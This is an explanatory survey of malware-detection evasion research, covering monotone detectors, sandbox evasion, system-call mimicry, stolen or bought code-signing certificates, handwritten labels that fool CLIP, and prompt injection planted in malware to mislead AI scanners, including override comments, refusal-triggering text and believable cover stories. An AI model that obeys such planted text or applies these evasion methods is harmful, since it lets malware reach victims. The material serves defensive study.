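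The unconstrained version with all features had the highest F1 of any detector in the study, but the white-box attack evaded it 96.5% of the time and the other four attackers 32–71% of the time. No attacker evaded MalSets, as the proof guarantees for any number of grafts. The experiment showed that this guarantee lowered F1 by nearly 10 points, or about a fifth.

MalSets is still far from accurate. If its precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 38.4 would mean that it missed more than 60% of malware and that more than 60% of its alarms were false. Ordinary detection was not good in this test either, because malware is rare and changes from month to month. MalSets scored slightly higher than DeepDrebin and well above the best earlier monotone method.

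Part of MalSets' lead over the monotone decision trees comes from using more features. With a fixed list of 100,000 features, the trees reached an F1 of 28.2. A version of MalSets with the same list and no language model scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets itself, so the language model isn't essential for a high F1. However, MalSets was better than that version at estimating which of its predictions were likely to be wrong.

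The evasion rates for the other detectors are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Herzog and colleagues calculated how each graft would change an app's features but didn't rebuild the apps. Given what Scano and colleagues found about much smaller changes, many apps with 100 grafts might not run.

The gap also narrows if the defender learns from attacks. In another test, the attacker disguised all the malware, and the defender retrained each month on disguised apps with their correct labels. The disguise then hid only 24.5% of the malware that the unconstrained version would otherwise have detected, and that version's F1 was 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. When the attacker also made the apps look harmless enough to avoid being chosen for labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 dropped to 30.3, while MalSets' stayed at 38.4.

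### Adversarial training as an alternative

A defender can also leave the detector unconstrained and train it on grafted malware. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) did this with an attack program that learns by trial and error which piece of code to graft next and when to test the result. In a black-box attack, the program trains against its own detector, then applies what it has learned to the real one, which returns only a verdict of malicious or harmless. Against seven kinds of detector with three sets of features, it evaded detection for 78.8% of malware within 20 tests, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack.

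McFadden and colleagues used a white-box version of REPLICANT for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, a new copy learned to attack the current detector, which then trained on all the successful disguises. They compared this with training on the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and tested both sets of detectors against both attacks. The table shows the average attack success rates.

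| Detectors trained on | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The older method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

REPLICANT produced better training examples because it tried many combinations of grafts while learning. The older method always takes the best next step, so it keeps returning to the same few grafts. Evasion rates for individual detectors varied widely around the averages. After the detectors were trained on REPLICANT's examples, the older attack still evaded one of them 51.2% of the time, but evaded a random forest only 3.7% of the time.

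Adversarial training lowered the average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years without further updates, it raised the average from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because training on disguised malware prepared the detectors for a wider range of apps. McFadden and colleagues used the same collection of apps as Herzog and colleagues but averaged over different detectors and periods, so these scores aren't directly comparable with MalSets' 38.4. Still, adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy less than a monotone constraint does.

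Its protection depends on the defender knowing which code an attacker might graft. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors using only half of their code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with the full collection. Any harmless app can supply new fragments, so a real attacker could easily find some that the defender hadn't used. MalSets doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every possible addition.

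Adversarial training can stay effective through regular updates if each update includes newly disguised malware. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors each month on ordinary apps alone, the success rate of a white-box REPLICANT attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly disguised malware to each update kept it at 0.6%. The average F1 was 49.0, close to the 49.8 achieved with ordinary updates and no adversarial training. But the attacker in this test never adapted its initial strategy to the updated detectors, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more than 0.6% of the time.

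### Hidden features and poisoned training data

An attacker can still lower a monotone detector's score by removing or hiding harmful features. If the ransomware in the example conceals both its encryption and its hidden window from the detector, it scores 0 with or without negative weights, and it still encrypts the victim's files. Only conserved features, which an attack can't work without, are hard to remove, and an attacker may still be able to hide them from the software that extracts them.

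Scano and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors adds harmless features and also obfuscates harmful ones, rewriting the app so that static analysis no longer recognises them. For example, an app can store a web address in scrambled form and restore it only when it runs. The attack alters only the parts of the app that most affect the detector. To check that the malware still worked, the researchers compared what the original and altered apps did when they ran, including which Android functions they called.

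The attack evaded four detectors at high rates with few queries and cut the number of detections on VirusTotal roughly in half. These results combine hiding features with adding them, so they don't show how well hiding alone would work against a monotone detector. Herzog and colleagues did not test hiding features. In MalSets, each of the 200 values depends on the feature with the largest contribution, so hiding that feature lowers the value to the next largest contribution. This would help an attacker less if the malware had other features that look almost as harmful.

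Merging interchangeable features helps against simple swaps, but the defender must know each swap in advance. A scrambled web address has no obvious equivalent to merge it with, because the attacker can scramble it differently every time.

The guarantee also assumes that the detector stays the same, so it doesn't cover poisoning of the training data. An attacker could publish harmless apps containing the features of malware they plan to release. Analysts would correctly label the apps harmless, and the next update would reduce the weight the detector gives those features. A monotone detector may be especially vulnerable to this. If one of the apps has every feature of the planned malware, the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the app, however many harmless features the app has.

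## Judging a program by its behaviour and its signature

The Android detectors, like Cylance's, examine a file without running it. Dynamic analysis examines what a program does when it runs. The game text in the Cylance bypass never ran, so it would not have appeared in a record of the malware's behaviour. Defenders can also check a program's digital signature, which identifies its publisher whatever the file looks like.

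### What a monitored run records

Analysts usually run a suspicious file in a sandbox. A program must send the operating system a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or contact a website. Monitoring software can log these calls. According to *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), sandboxes typically record calls to Windows functions, network traffic, and changes to files and to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

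Ransomware seems easy to detect with this method. Encryption is a conserved feature, because without it the victim has no reason to pay, and it leaves behind files that the program has opened, overwritten and often renamed.

Encrypted data also looks random. Detectors measure this with entropy, which for a file is

H = −Σ p_b·log₂ p_b,

where p_b is the share of bytes with the value b and the sum runs over all 256 possible values. If every byte is the same, H is 0. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8 bits per byte, and encrypted data comes very close to that.

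Compressed data also has high entropy, which makes entropy an unreliable sign of encryption. Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, measured how entropy changes as ransomware encrypts more of a file. Encrypting each additional tenth of the file raised the entropy of a typical old-format Excel spreadsheet by about 0.35 bits, but that of an MP4 video, which is already compressed, by only 0.0036 bits. Ransomware has to encrypt something, but several families, including BlackCat and Akira, encrypt only parts of each file, which makes the change smaller still.

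Many detectors evaluate each process, or running program, separately, so an attacker can also evade them by dividing the work among cooperating processes. In *The Naked Sun*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2019) did this with ransomware, so that each process did too little to look suspicious. With 18 processes, the accuracy of a leading classifier fell from 98.6% to 0%, and the ransomware still encrypted all the user's files. The method also worked against a commercial product whose design the researchers didn't know.

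Files still change regardless of which process changes them, so Minerva, a newer detector, uses features of the activity on each file. *Survival of the Stealthiest* (2026) reports Minerva's accuracy as 99.45% and looks for ransomware that could evade such detectors by encrypting files slowly and only in part. Slow encryption, however, gives the victim more time to notice the attack.

Defenders can also plant decoy files that no legitimate program should alter. But as Ineza and colleagues point out, a detector that monitors ransomware as it runs often reacts only after the victim has lost some data. The ShieldFS system reduces the damage by copying files as programs change them and restoring the originals if it classifies a program as ransomware.

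### Harmful calls among harmless ones

Attackers can add harmless behaviour to a program just as they can add harmless text to a file. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how this could defeat pH, a detector that learns which sequences of six consecutive system calls a program normally makes. During an attack, pH counts the sequences it hasn't seen before.

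A simpler detector might learn only which pairs of calls a program makes in a row. If the program normally makes the calls A, B, C and D in that order, the detector knows the pairs AB, BC and CD. An attacker who has taken control of the program and needs only A and D would produce the unknown pair AD by making those two calls in a row. If B and C don't interfere with the attack, the attacker can avoid this by making all four calls. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as this kind of filler. For example, a program can open a file and immediately close it again.

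They turned the search for a disguise into a calculation. Let M₁, M₂, …, M_n be the calls the attack needs, and let N* stand for any number of filler calls, including none. The disguised versions of the attack are all the sequences of the form

N* M₁ N* M₂ N* … N* M_n N*.

A disguise exists if the detector accepts at least one of these sequences. A computer could check this in less than a second.

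Wagner and Soto tried the method on a published attack against a file server. At first they couldn't disguise the attack, because it used three kinds of call that the server had never made in training. They rewrote it without those calls, and their program then found a sequence of more than 130 calls that hid the eight the attack needed. They had to change the attack to evade the detector, but the new version achieved a similar result.

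They confirmed that a related detector would accept the sequence, but never ran it as a working attack. They also tested only one attack on one program, which shows that the weakness exists but not how often attackers could use it.

They recommended that detectors also check the details of each call. pH recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the list of passwords. A detector could also score harmful calls individually and never let harmless ones lower the score, as the monotone models for activity logs do. Adding harmless calls then wouldn't help an attacker, but the detector would have to recognise each harmful call without relying on the order of the calls.

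### Malware that stays inactive during a test

A monitored run reveals nothing if the malware stays inactive throughout. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes how malware has come to recognise test environments. Early checks looked for traces of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that many sandboxes use. As defenders hid those traces, malware began to measure small differences in timing, and later to look for signs of a real user, such as documents and mouse movements, which a sandbox may lack.

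Some malware delays its attack until a sandbox test is over. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a dataset of ransomware behaviour, notes that this can work because sandboxes usually run a file for a limited time.

Defenders can make the sandbox more realistic, run files on physical computers or compare a file's behaviour in several environments. If the behaviour differs between environments, that suggests the file is malicious, because few harmless programs have a reason to act differently under analysis. In the 2026 work on bypass rules, a language model writes rules that interfere with a program's checks for a sandbox. These rules exposed behaviour in known malware families that ordinary sandbox runs had missed. All of these methods take more time per file, which matters to a company that checks a great many files.

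### A detector built from several components

Commercial antivirus products usually combine quick checks with slow ones, but their makers rarely disclose the details. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open detector of this kind, called OBELISK, and measured its accuracy, speed and resistance to attack. It has three levels:

1. A list of 236 byte patterns found in known malware, and a list of known harmless Windows files. A match with either settles the matter immediately.
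2. A static model made of decision trees, which estimates the probability p that a file is malicious.
3. A neural network called Nebula, which analyses a report of the program's behaviour. The report comes from an emulator, software that imitates Windows and runs the program inside the imitation.

These byte patterns are also known as signatures, but they have nothing to do with digital signatures.

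Extracting the features for the static model took about 0.26 seconds per file, while emulation took about 8.1 seconds. The standard design emulates every file that the first two levels don't settle. The static model can only flag files, not clear them, so nearly all harmless programs go through emulation, and the average file takes at least 4 seconds.

The faster designs emulate a file only if p, the estimated probability that it is malicious, lies between two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ. They pass the file as harmless if p ≤ δ and flag it if p ≥ 1 − δ. At the highest setting tested, δ was about 0.037, so the designs emulated only files with p between 3.7% and 96.3%. Some designs also trained Nebula only on such uncertain files.

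| Design | Which files get the run | Reports used to train Nebula | Average time per file | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All files not settled earlier | 67,611 | At least 4 seconds | Highest in almost every test |
| Two thresholds, full training | Uncertain files only | 67,611 | Roughly a tenth of that | Next highest, at middle values of δ |
| Two thresholds, reduced training | Uncertain files only | 3,373 to 59,461 | Roughly a tenth of that | Lowest |

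On ordinary files, the detector lost very little accuracy by running faster. With reduced training and the highest δ, it caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false positives. Sending more files to the slow level lowered the share of malware caught, because Nebula was less accurate than the static model.

Ponte and colleagues then disguised 700 malicious files by inserting content from harmless programs or adding bytes at the end. They varied what the attacker knew, from nothing about OBELISK to full knowledge of its byte patterns and static model. They counted an attack as successful if any disguise for a file worked.

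In the standard design, the byte patterns stopped about 75% of the disguised files when the attacker didn't know the patterns, partly because content copied from other programs sometimes matched one. When the attacker did know the patterns, that share fell to about 25%. *SLIFER* (2024), which describes an earlier detector from the same group, reports the same benefit, but also reports that adding content can stop some patterns from matching because they apply only to files of a certain size.

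When trained on only 3,373 reports, Nebula caught almost none of the disguised files that had got past the first two levels. Even with full training, it added little. The disguise should not have helped against Nebula, because the added content never ran and the malware behaved as before. Nebula missed the files because it wasn't good enough at recognising malware from its behaviour, not because the malware mimicked harmless programs or stayed inactive under test.

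The experiment therefore does not support the idea that each extra component makes a detector more robust. A component helps only if it can recognise files that the others miss and those files reach it. Ponte and colleagues expect real resistance to be lower than they measured, because no attack targeted Nebula directly or used the complete system's output to improve the disguises. The attacks also slowed the detector, because larger files took longer to process and files that got past the early levels triggered the slow run. An attacker might exploit this to overload the system.

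### Files that never reach the slow check

Few files get a monitored run because it takes much longer than a static check. Consider a hypothetical company that receives a million files a day, with a static check that takes 0.25 seconds per file and a monitored run that takes 8 seconds. Doing both for every file would take 8.25 million seconds of computing a day, which would require 96 computers running around the clock. If the static check is uncertain about 5% of the files and only those get the monitored run, the total falls to 650,000 seconds, or 8 computers.

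Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 disguised pieces of malware. The static check flags 100, passes 600 with high confidence, and sends the 300 uncertain cases to a monitored run, which catches 90% of the malware it examines. The run misses 30, so 630 get through, including the 600 that were never run.

| Files that get the monitored run | Computers needed | Malware that gets through if the run catches 90% | Malware that gets through if the run catches 99% |
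|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain files only | 8 | 630 | 603 |
| Every file | 96 | 90 | 9 |

If a system uses a static check to decide which files to run, improving the run-time check from 90% to 99% hardly helps. The attacker does best by making malware look so harmless to the static check that it is never run, which requires fooling only one model. Ponte and colleagues found this weakness in OBELISK at high values of δ, where a wider range of files passed without being run.

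The same thing happened to ShieldFS. It could examine all running processes together, which might have revealed ransomware that had split its work among them, but it did so only when its check of a single process was inconclusive. De Gaspari and colleagues report that each of their processes looked so clearly harmless that the wider check never started.

The company could also run a random 2% of the files that pass the static check. With about 940,000 such files a day, this would take roughly two more computers. A single disguised file would probably still escape, but if an attacker sent 200, the chance that at least one would be run is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Random sampling helps most against attackers who send many related files, since catching one could help the company find the others. It does little against malware made for a single victim.

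### Why a digital signature can't be forged

Publishers sign programs with a private key, and the matching public key is used to check the signature. They sign a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the signed content. If an attacker changes that content or copies the signature to another program, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

An attacker needs the private key to make a valid signature for a new file. In RSA, a widely used method, working out the private key from the public one means splitting a number into its two prime factors. Industry rules require this number to have at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits, and no publicly known method could factor it in a realistic time on existing computers.

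Trial and error doesn't help an attacker forge a signature. EvadeML could disguise malicious PDFs because the detector's score showed which changes brought them closer to passing. A signature check returns only valid or invalid, so an almost correct signature fails just like a random one.

The user must also know whose public key it is. A certification authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that links the publisher's name to the key. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) lists what can still go wrong. Without breaking the cryptography, someone may steal a private key, obtain a certificate without being entitled to it, or get malicious code signed through a legitimate signing system.

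The rules for code-signing certificates have become stricter. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), publishers have had to keep their private keys in secure hardware since June 2023, which makes the keys harder to copy. Certificates issued since March 2026 can be valid for at most 460 days. But secure hardware doesn't stop criminals from signing malware with their own certificates.

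### Signatures for sale

From May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signatures to other criminals. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the group used Artifact Signing, Microsoft's service for signing software. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group obtained more than a thousand certificates, each valid for 72 hours. Customers uploaded their malware and got it back with a genuine signature.

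One customer, a ransomware group called Vanilla Tempest, had fake Microsoft Teams installers signed. It bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to a fraudulent download page. The installer gave the attackers remote access to the victim's computer, and in some cases they then installed the Rhysida ransomware.

Fox Tempest charged $5,000 to $9,000, with faster service for those who paid more. That is an expensive form of imitation compared with adding text to a file, which is free. Ransomware groups evidently still found it worth paying for, and Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) puts the service's proceeds in the millions of dollars. Microsoft revoked the certificates and, in May 2026, seized the group's website. Fox Tempest had already adapted to earlier countermeasures, and responded to Microsoft's efforts by trying to move customers to another signing service.

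The account comes from Microsoft, whose own identity checks failed, and it gives no figures for how much more often the malware evaded detection because it was signed. The prices are indirect evidence that customers expected a real advantage.

Criminals can also steal certificates. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* describes how an attacker sent a malicious file, disguised as a customer's screenshot, to the support staff of DigiCert, a certification authority. The attacker gained access to codes and used them to collect certificates that DigiCert had approved for other companies but not yet delivered. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, including 27 that it linked to the attacker. Some had already been used to sign malware.

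### Who signed it and whether it is safe

The signature on the fake Teams installer proved that someone with a particular private key had signed that exact file. The certificate linked the key to a name, but the person using it had very likely stolen that name. Even a correct name wouldn't have shown that the installer was safe. The CA/Browser Forum states that these certificates identify only the publisher, not any particular piece of software. An honest company can also sign malware by mistake if an attacker alters its program first. Many harmless programs have no signature.

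The monotone detector by Incer and colleagues counts a missing signature against a program. An attacker who obtains a certificate that the detector trusts can sign a malicious program, which may lower its score despite the monotone design.

A signature is more useful when the defender knows who should have signed the program. The fake Teams installer would have passed a check for any valid signature, but probably not a check for Microsoft's signature.

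## Written messages that mislead models able to read

Anyone can type a trusted company's name into a program file as plain text, whereas creating a valid digital signature requires a secret key. Older detectors treated such text as strings to match or count. A language model can understand the text, and may treat a false claim about a program as evidence of what the program is. Image models that can read have the same weakness, and can classify an object by a handwritten label next to it instead of by its appearance.

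### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

CLIP, the OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers u, and the other turns a text into a list v of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's list. The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity,

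cos(u, v) = (u_1·v_1 + … + u_n·v_n) / (|u|·|v|),

where |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP chooses the caption most similar to the picture. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so a network that recognises written words can match more pictures correctly. OpenAI found that parts of CLIP respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man.

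In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder describes other examples in which the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza, and dollar signs made it classify a poodle as a piggy bank. These attacks need only a pen and paper, unlike the printed glasses of 2016, which required calculation.

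Labels are usually accurate, and a jar labelled "honey" nearly always contains honey. But anyone can add a false label, so writing on an object is a superficial feature. The captions also contributed to CLIP's mistake. Better-worded ones greatly reduced such errors, so CLIP had recognised more of the scene than its answer suggested.

### Sticky notes and newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn". For comparison, the researchers made one copy of each photograph with the writing covered and another with typed text replacing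 the handwriting.

Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. A model that scored below 50% chose the written word more often than the object's name.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's large version) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
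| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Of the 111 models, 99 match images with captions as CLIP does. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with typed text, and larger notes reduced it more. One network design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on which collection of images and captions it was trained on.

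Both LLaVA models in the table use the image network from the CLIP model in the first row, but the larger one was much harder to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models also tended to understand written text better. This suggests that a model can read the note and still resist the attack, by distinguishing the word on the note from the object beside it. Size alone isn't enough, though. A version of Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%.

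GPT-4o made few mistakes, and the newest models in the test date from mid-2025, so later ones may do better. But these notes were a mild attack, because the words had nothing to do with the objects and nobody tried to make them believable or find the wording that worked best against a particular model.

### Switching off the parts that read

A defender can also stop an image model from using text. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) did this with versions of CLIP built from attention heads, small components that each gather information from selected parts of the picture. The heads pass that information to a summary, which the model compares with the captions.

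To find the heads that read, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured

T = attention to the area with text / attention to the whole picture,

added up over all the photographs. A few heads in the second half of the network had much higher scores than the rest. Hufe and colleagues switched off heads in order of T, skipping any whose removal didn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This required no retraining and affected at most about 10% of the heads.

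In one large version of CLIP, misleading words lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 79.8% to 51.9%. With the reading heads switched off, the model scored 79.5% on ordinary pictures and 72.2% on those with misleading words. In a medical model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the same defence recovered up to 19.

Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, which they considered infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to improve a written word. But an attacker could search for effective words, fonts and positions by trial and error, as EvadeML did with changes to PDFs. The defence protects only the summary. Chatbots such as LLaVA also use information about individual parts of the picture, so the text may still reach the language model.

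The defence also makes models less able to use genuine text. This matters little for skin lesions, but more for medicines, where two identical white bottles may differ only in the name on the label. Accuracy fell only slightly on ordinary test pictures, but most of these showed things like animals, food and aircraft, which a model can usually recognise without reading. The small drop therefore understates the effect on tasks that depend on text. Hufe and colleagues recommend the method only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading.

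### Messages to AI malware analysts

Many security tools now extract text and other evidence from a suspicious file and ask a language model whether the file is malicious. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the file and hope the model follows them, a technique called prompt injection.

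Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The code contained a message telling any AI that read it to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message. The program looked unfinished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

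Later that year, Koi Security found a message in a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. The package posed as a popular programming tool and stole passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed it. The message, in a line that never ran, told AI readers that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads, but that doesn't show that the message worked, because npm had left the package online even after another organisation identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Koi doesn't know whether the message fooled any tool, but it did alert Koi's own scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI.

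Such messages have since become more common. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family has a false comment that the script only calculates prime numbers. Fetterman found the identical comment in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers. Groups linked to governments also use the method. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case connected to North Korea.

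In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The Cylance bypass succeeded far more often, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, and an attacker can send out many files.

### Making the model refuse

Some messages are meant to keep the model from reaching any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an npm package from June 2026 that opened with text resembling a request for forbidden weapons information. AI companies often put a safety filter around a model, and the attacker wanted this filter to stop the analysis.

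Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tried the file on several models. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini refused when a program called it directly. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen identified both the malware and the planted message. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted its answer. The attack therefore worked in some setups without misleading the model about the code.

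A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner treats it as a pass. Cohen recommends treating it as a missing result and sending the file to another kind of check or to a person. This keeps a refusal from letting the file through, but it adds work, which an attacker could increase by sending many files that cause refusals.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports a similar comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. It also mentions a package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its input limit before it got to the malicious code.

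### A believable cover story

A false explanation can mislead a model when a direct instruction fails. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malware to present each program as part of a genuine security product. Security products also monitor other programs and start automatically, so the text gave an innocent reason for the suspicious functions the model could see. The text never ran, and the researchers left the programs' instructions unchanged.

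The researchers started with 50 malicious Windows programs and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified as malicious. Direct instructions to change the verdict didn't make Gemini call any of them harmless, but the cover story made it call 30 of them harmless.

| Model | Called harmless | Given any verdict other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% |
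| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% |

The last column may overstate the effect on GPT and Claude. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them only suspicious from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an older model, which malware analysts were already using in June 2025. Even so, a verdict of "suspicious" instead of "malicious" can delay a file's investigation.

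The story had to explain the evidence. In an earlier version of the experiment, Gemini called 40.0% of the files harmless when the text presented them as academic samples, 51.4% as authorised security tests, and 82.9% as a security product. An adapted story changed Gemini's verdict to harmless on only 16 of 40 Linux programs. Many of these programs resembled malware for small internet-connected devices, on which a security product is less plausible.

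### How a message differs from harmless strings

These messages are additive attacks, like the game text in the Cylance bypass. The game text worked because Cylance's model had learned to associate it with safe files, but these messages work through their meaning. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, can use the same text against many models, and can reword it if a defender blocks one version. The ALIBI results show that models still differ greatly in how they respond.

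A message can also change how a model interprets the rest of the evidence. In the invented ransomware detector, harmless strings could only offset the points for encryption. But if a language model accepts a claim that the program makes backups, the encryption itself stops counting as a sign of harm. MalSets, the monotone Android detector, prevents this by processing each feature separately. A language model reads all the evidence together, which helps it understand unfamiliar programs but also lets added text influence how it interprets everything else.

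### Treating a file's contents as data

The usual advice is to mark the file's contents clearly and tell the model to examine them without following any instructions inside. This addresses commands but not cover stories, which contain no commands. Choi and colleagues therefore warned Gemini more broadly that an attacker might control all text and metadata in the file, and told it to verify any claims in the file about the program. With this warning, Gemini classified 15 of 35 malicious programs as harmless, down from 29.

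That is a large improvement, but 43% of the malware still passed as harmless. The test also contained only malware, so it couldn't show whether the warning made the model flag more harmless programs. Accurate comments, product names and documentation often explain why a program needs an unusual function, and a model that discounts them all loses that information.

Choi and colleagues suggest having ordinary software check some claims before the model sees them. If a file contains a company's name, the software can check whether that company signed it and mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. The model could then still use genuine information. They haven't tested this. The method would leave the claims of unsigned harmless programs unverified, and a stolen signing certificate could make a false claim look verified.

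Defenders can also treat the message as a warning sign, as Koi's scanner did. Fetterman points out that a message must be readable to affect a model, so a scanner can always find it. But finding a message doesn't show that it is false. A command to an AI looks out of place in a program, whereas ALIBI's cover story resembled ordinary product documentation. Teaching material about prompt injection may also legitimately contain commands to an AI.

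### Basing the verdict on what the code does

Another defence is to let the model describe the evidence but not decide the verdict. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, had language models list claims about a program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then calculated

score = Σ w·m,

where w is the weight of a claim's category and m is a multiplier that rises with severity. An analyst can see which claims led to the verdict and can change the rule without running the model again.

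Using a fixed rule made the verdicts less accurate. Choi tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, and all six did 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points better when they gave the verdict directly. A fixed list of categories can't capture everything a model may consider when it weighs the evidence as a whole. Removing certain indicators from the evidence also reduced malware detection more under the fixed rule than under direct verdicts.

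Choi didn't test the rule against planted messages, which could exploit its negative weight of −1.5 for signs of harmlessness. Suppose a model reports a suspicious function with severity 4 and a possible method of starting automatically with severity 3. The score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1.0 = 4.75. If a message leads the model to also report two signs of harmlessness, each with severity 5, each adds −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25, and the score falls to 0.25. Removing the negative weight would prevent this, but a message could still lead the model to omit signs of harm or rate them as less severe.

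Checks that don't involve a language model avoid the problem. The security company Socket, which found similar messages in Python packages, says they are "not a magical bypass against static detection" (quoted in WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary*, 2026). The package that made Claude refuse supposedly contained only definitions for programmers, but Cohen points out that it ran a script automatically on installation. It also unscrambled a large block of text and ran it as code. Monitoring the package as it runs would record such actions, and the comment would have no effect because it never runs.

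A program's actions don't always reveal its purpose. Ransomware and a backup program both encrypt files, and the backup program's documentation may be the quickest way to tell them apart. A scanner could treat written claims as a monotone detector treats features, counting them as evidence that a program is malicious but never as evidence that it is safe. But then honest documentation could no longer clear the backup program.
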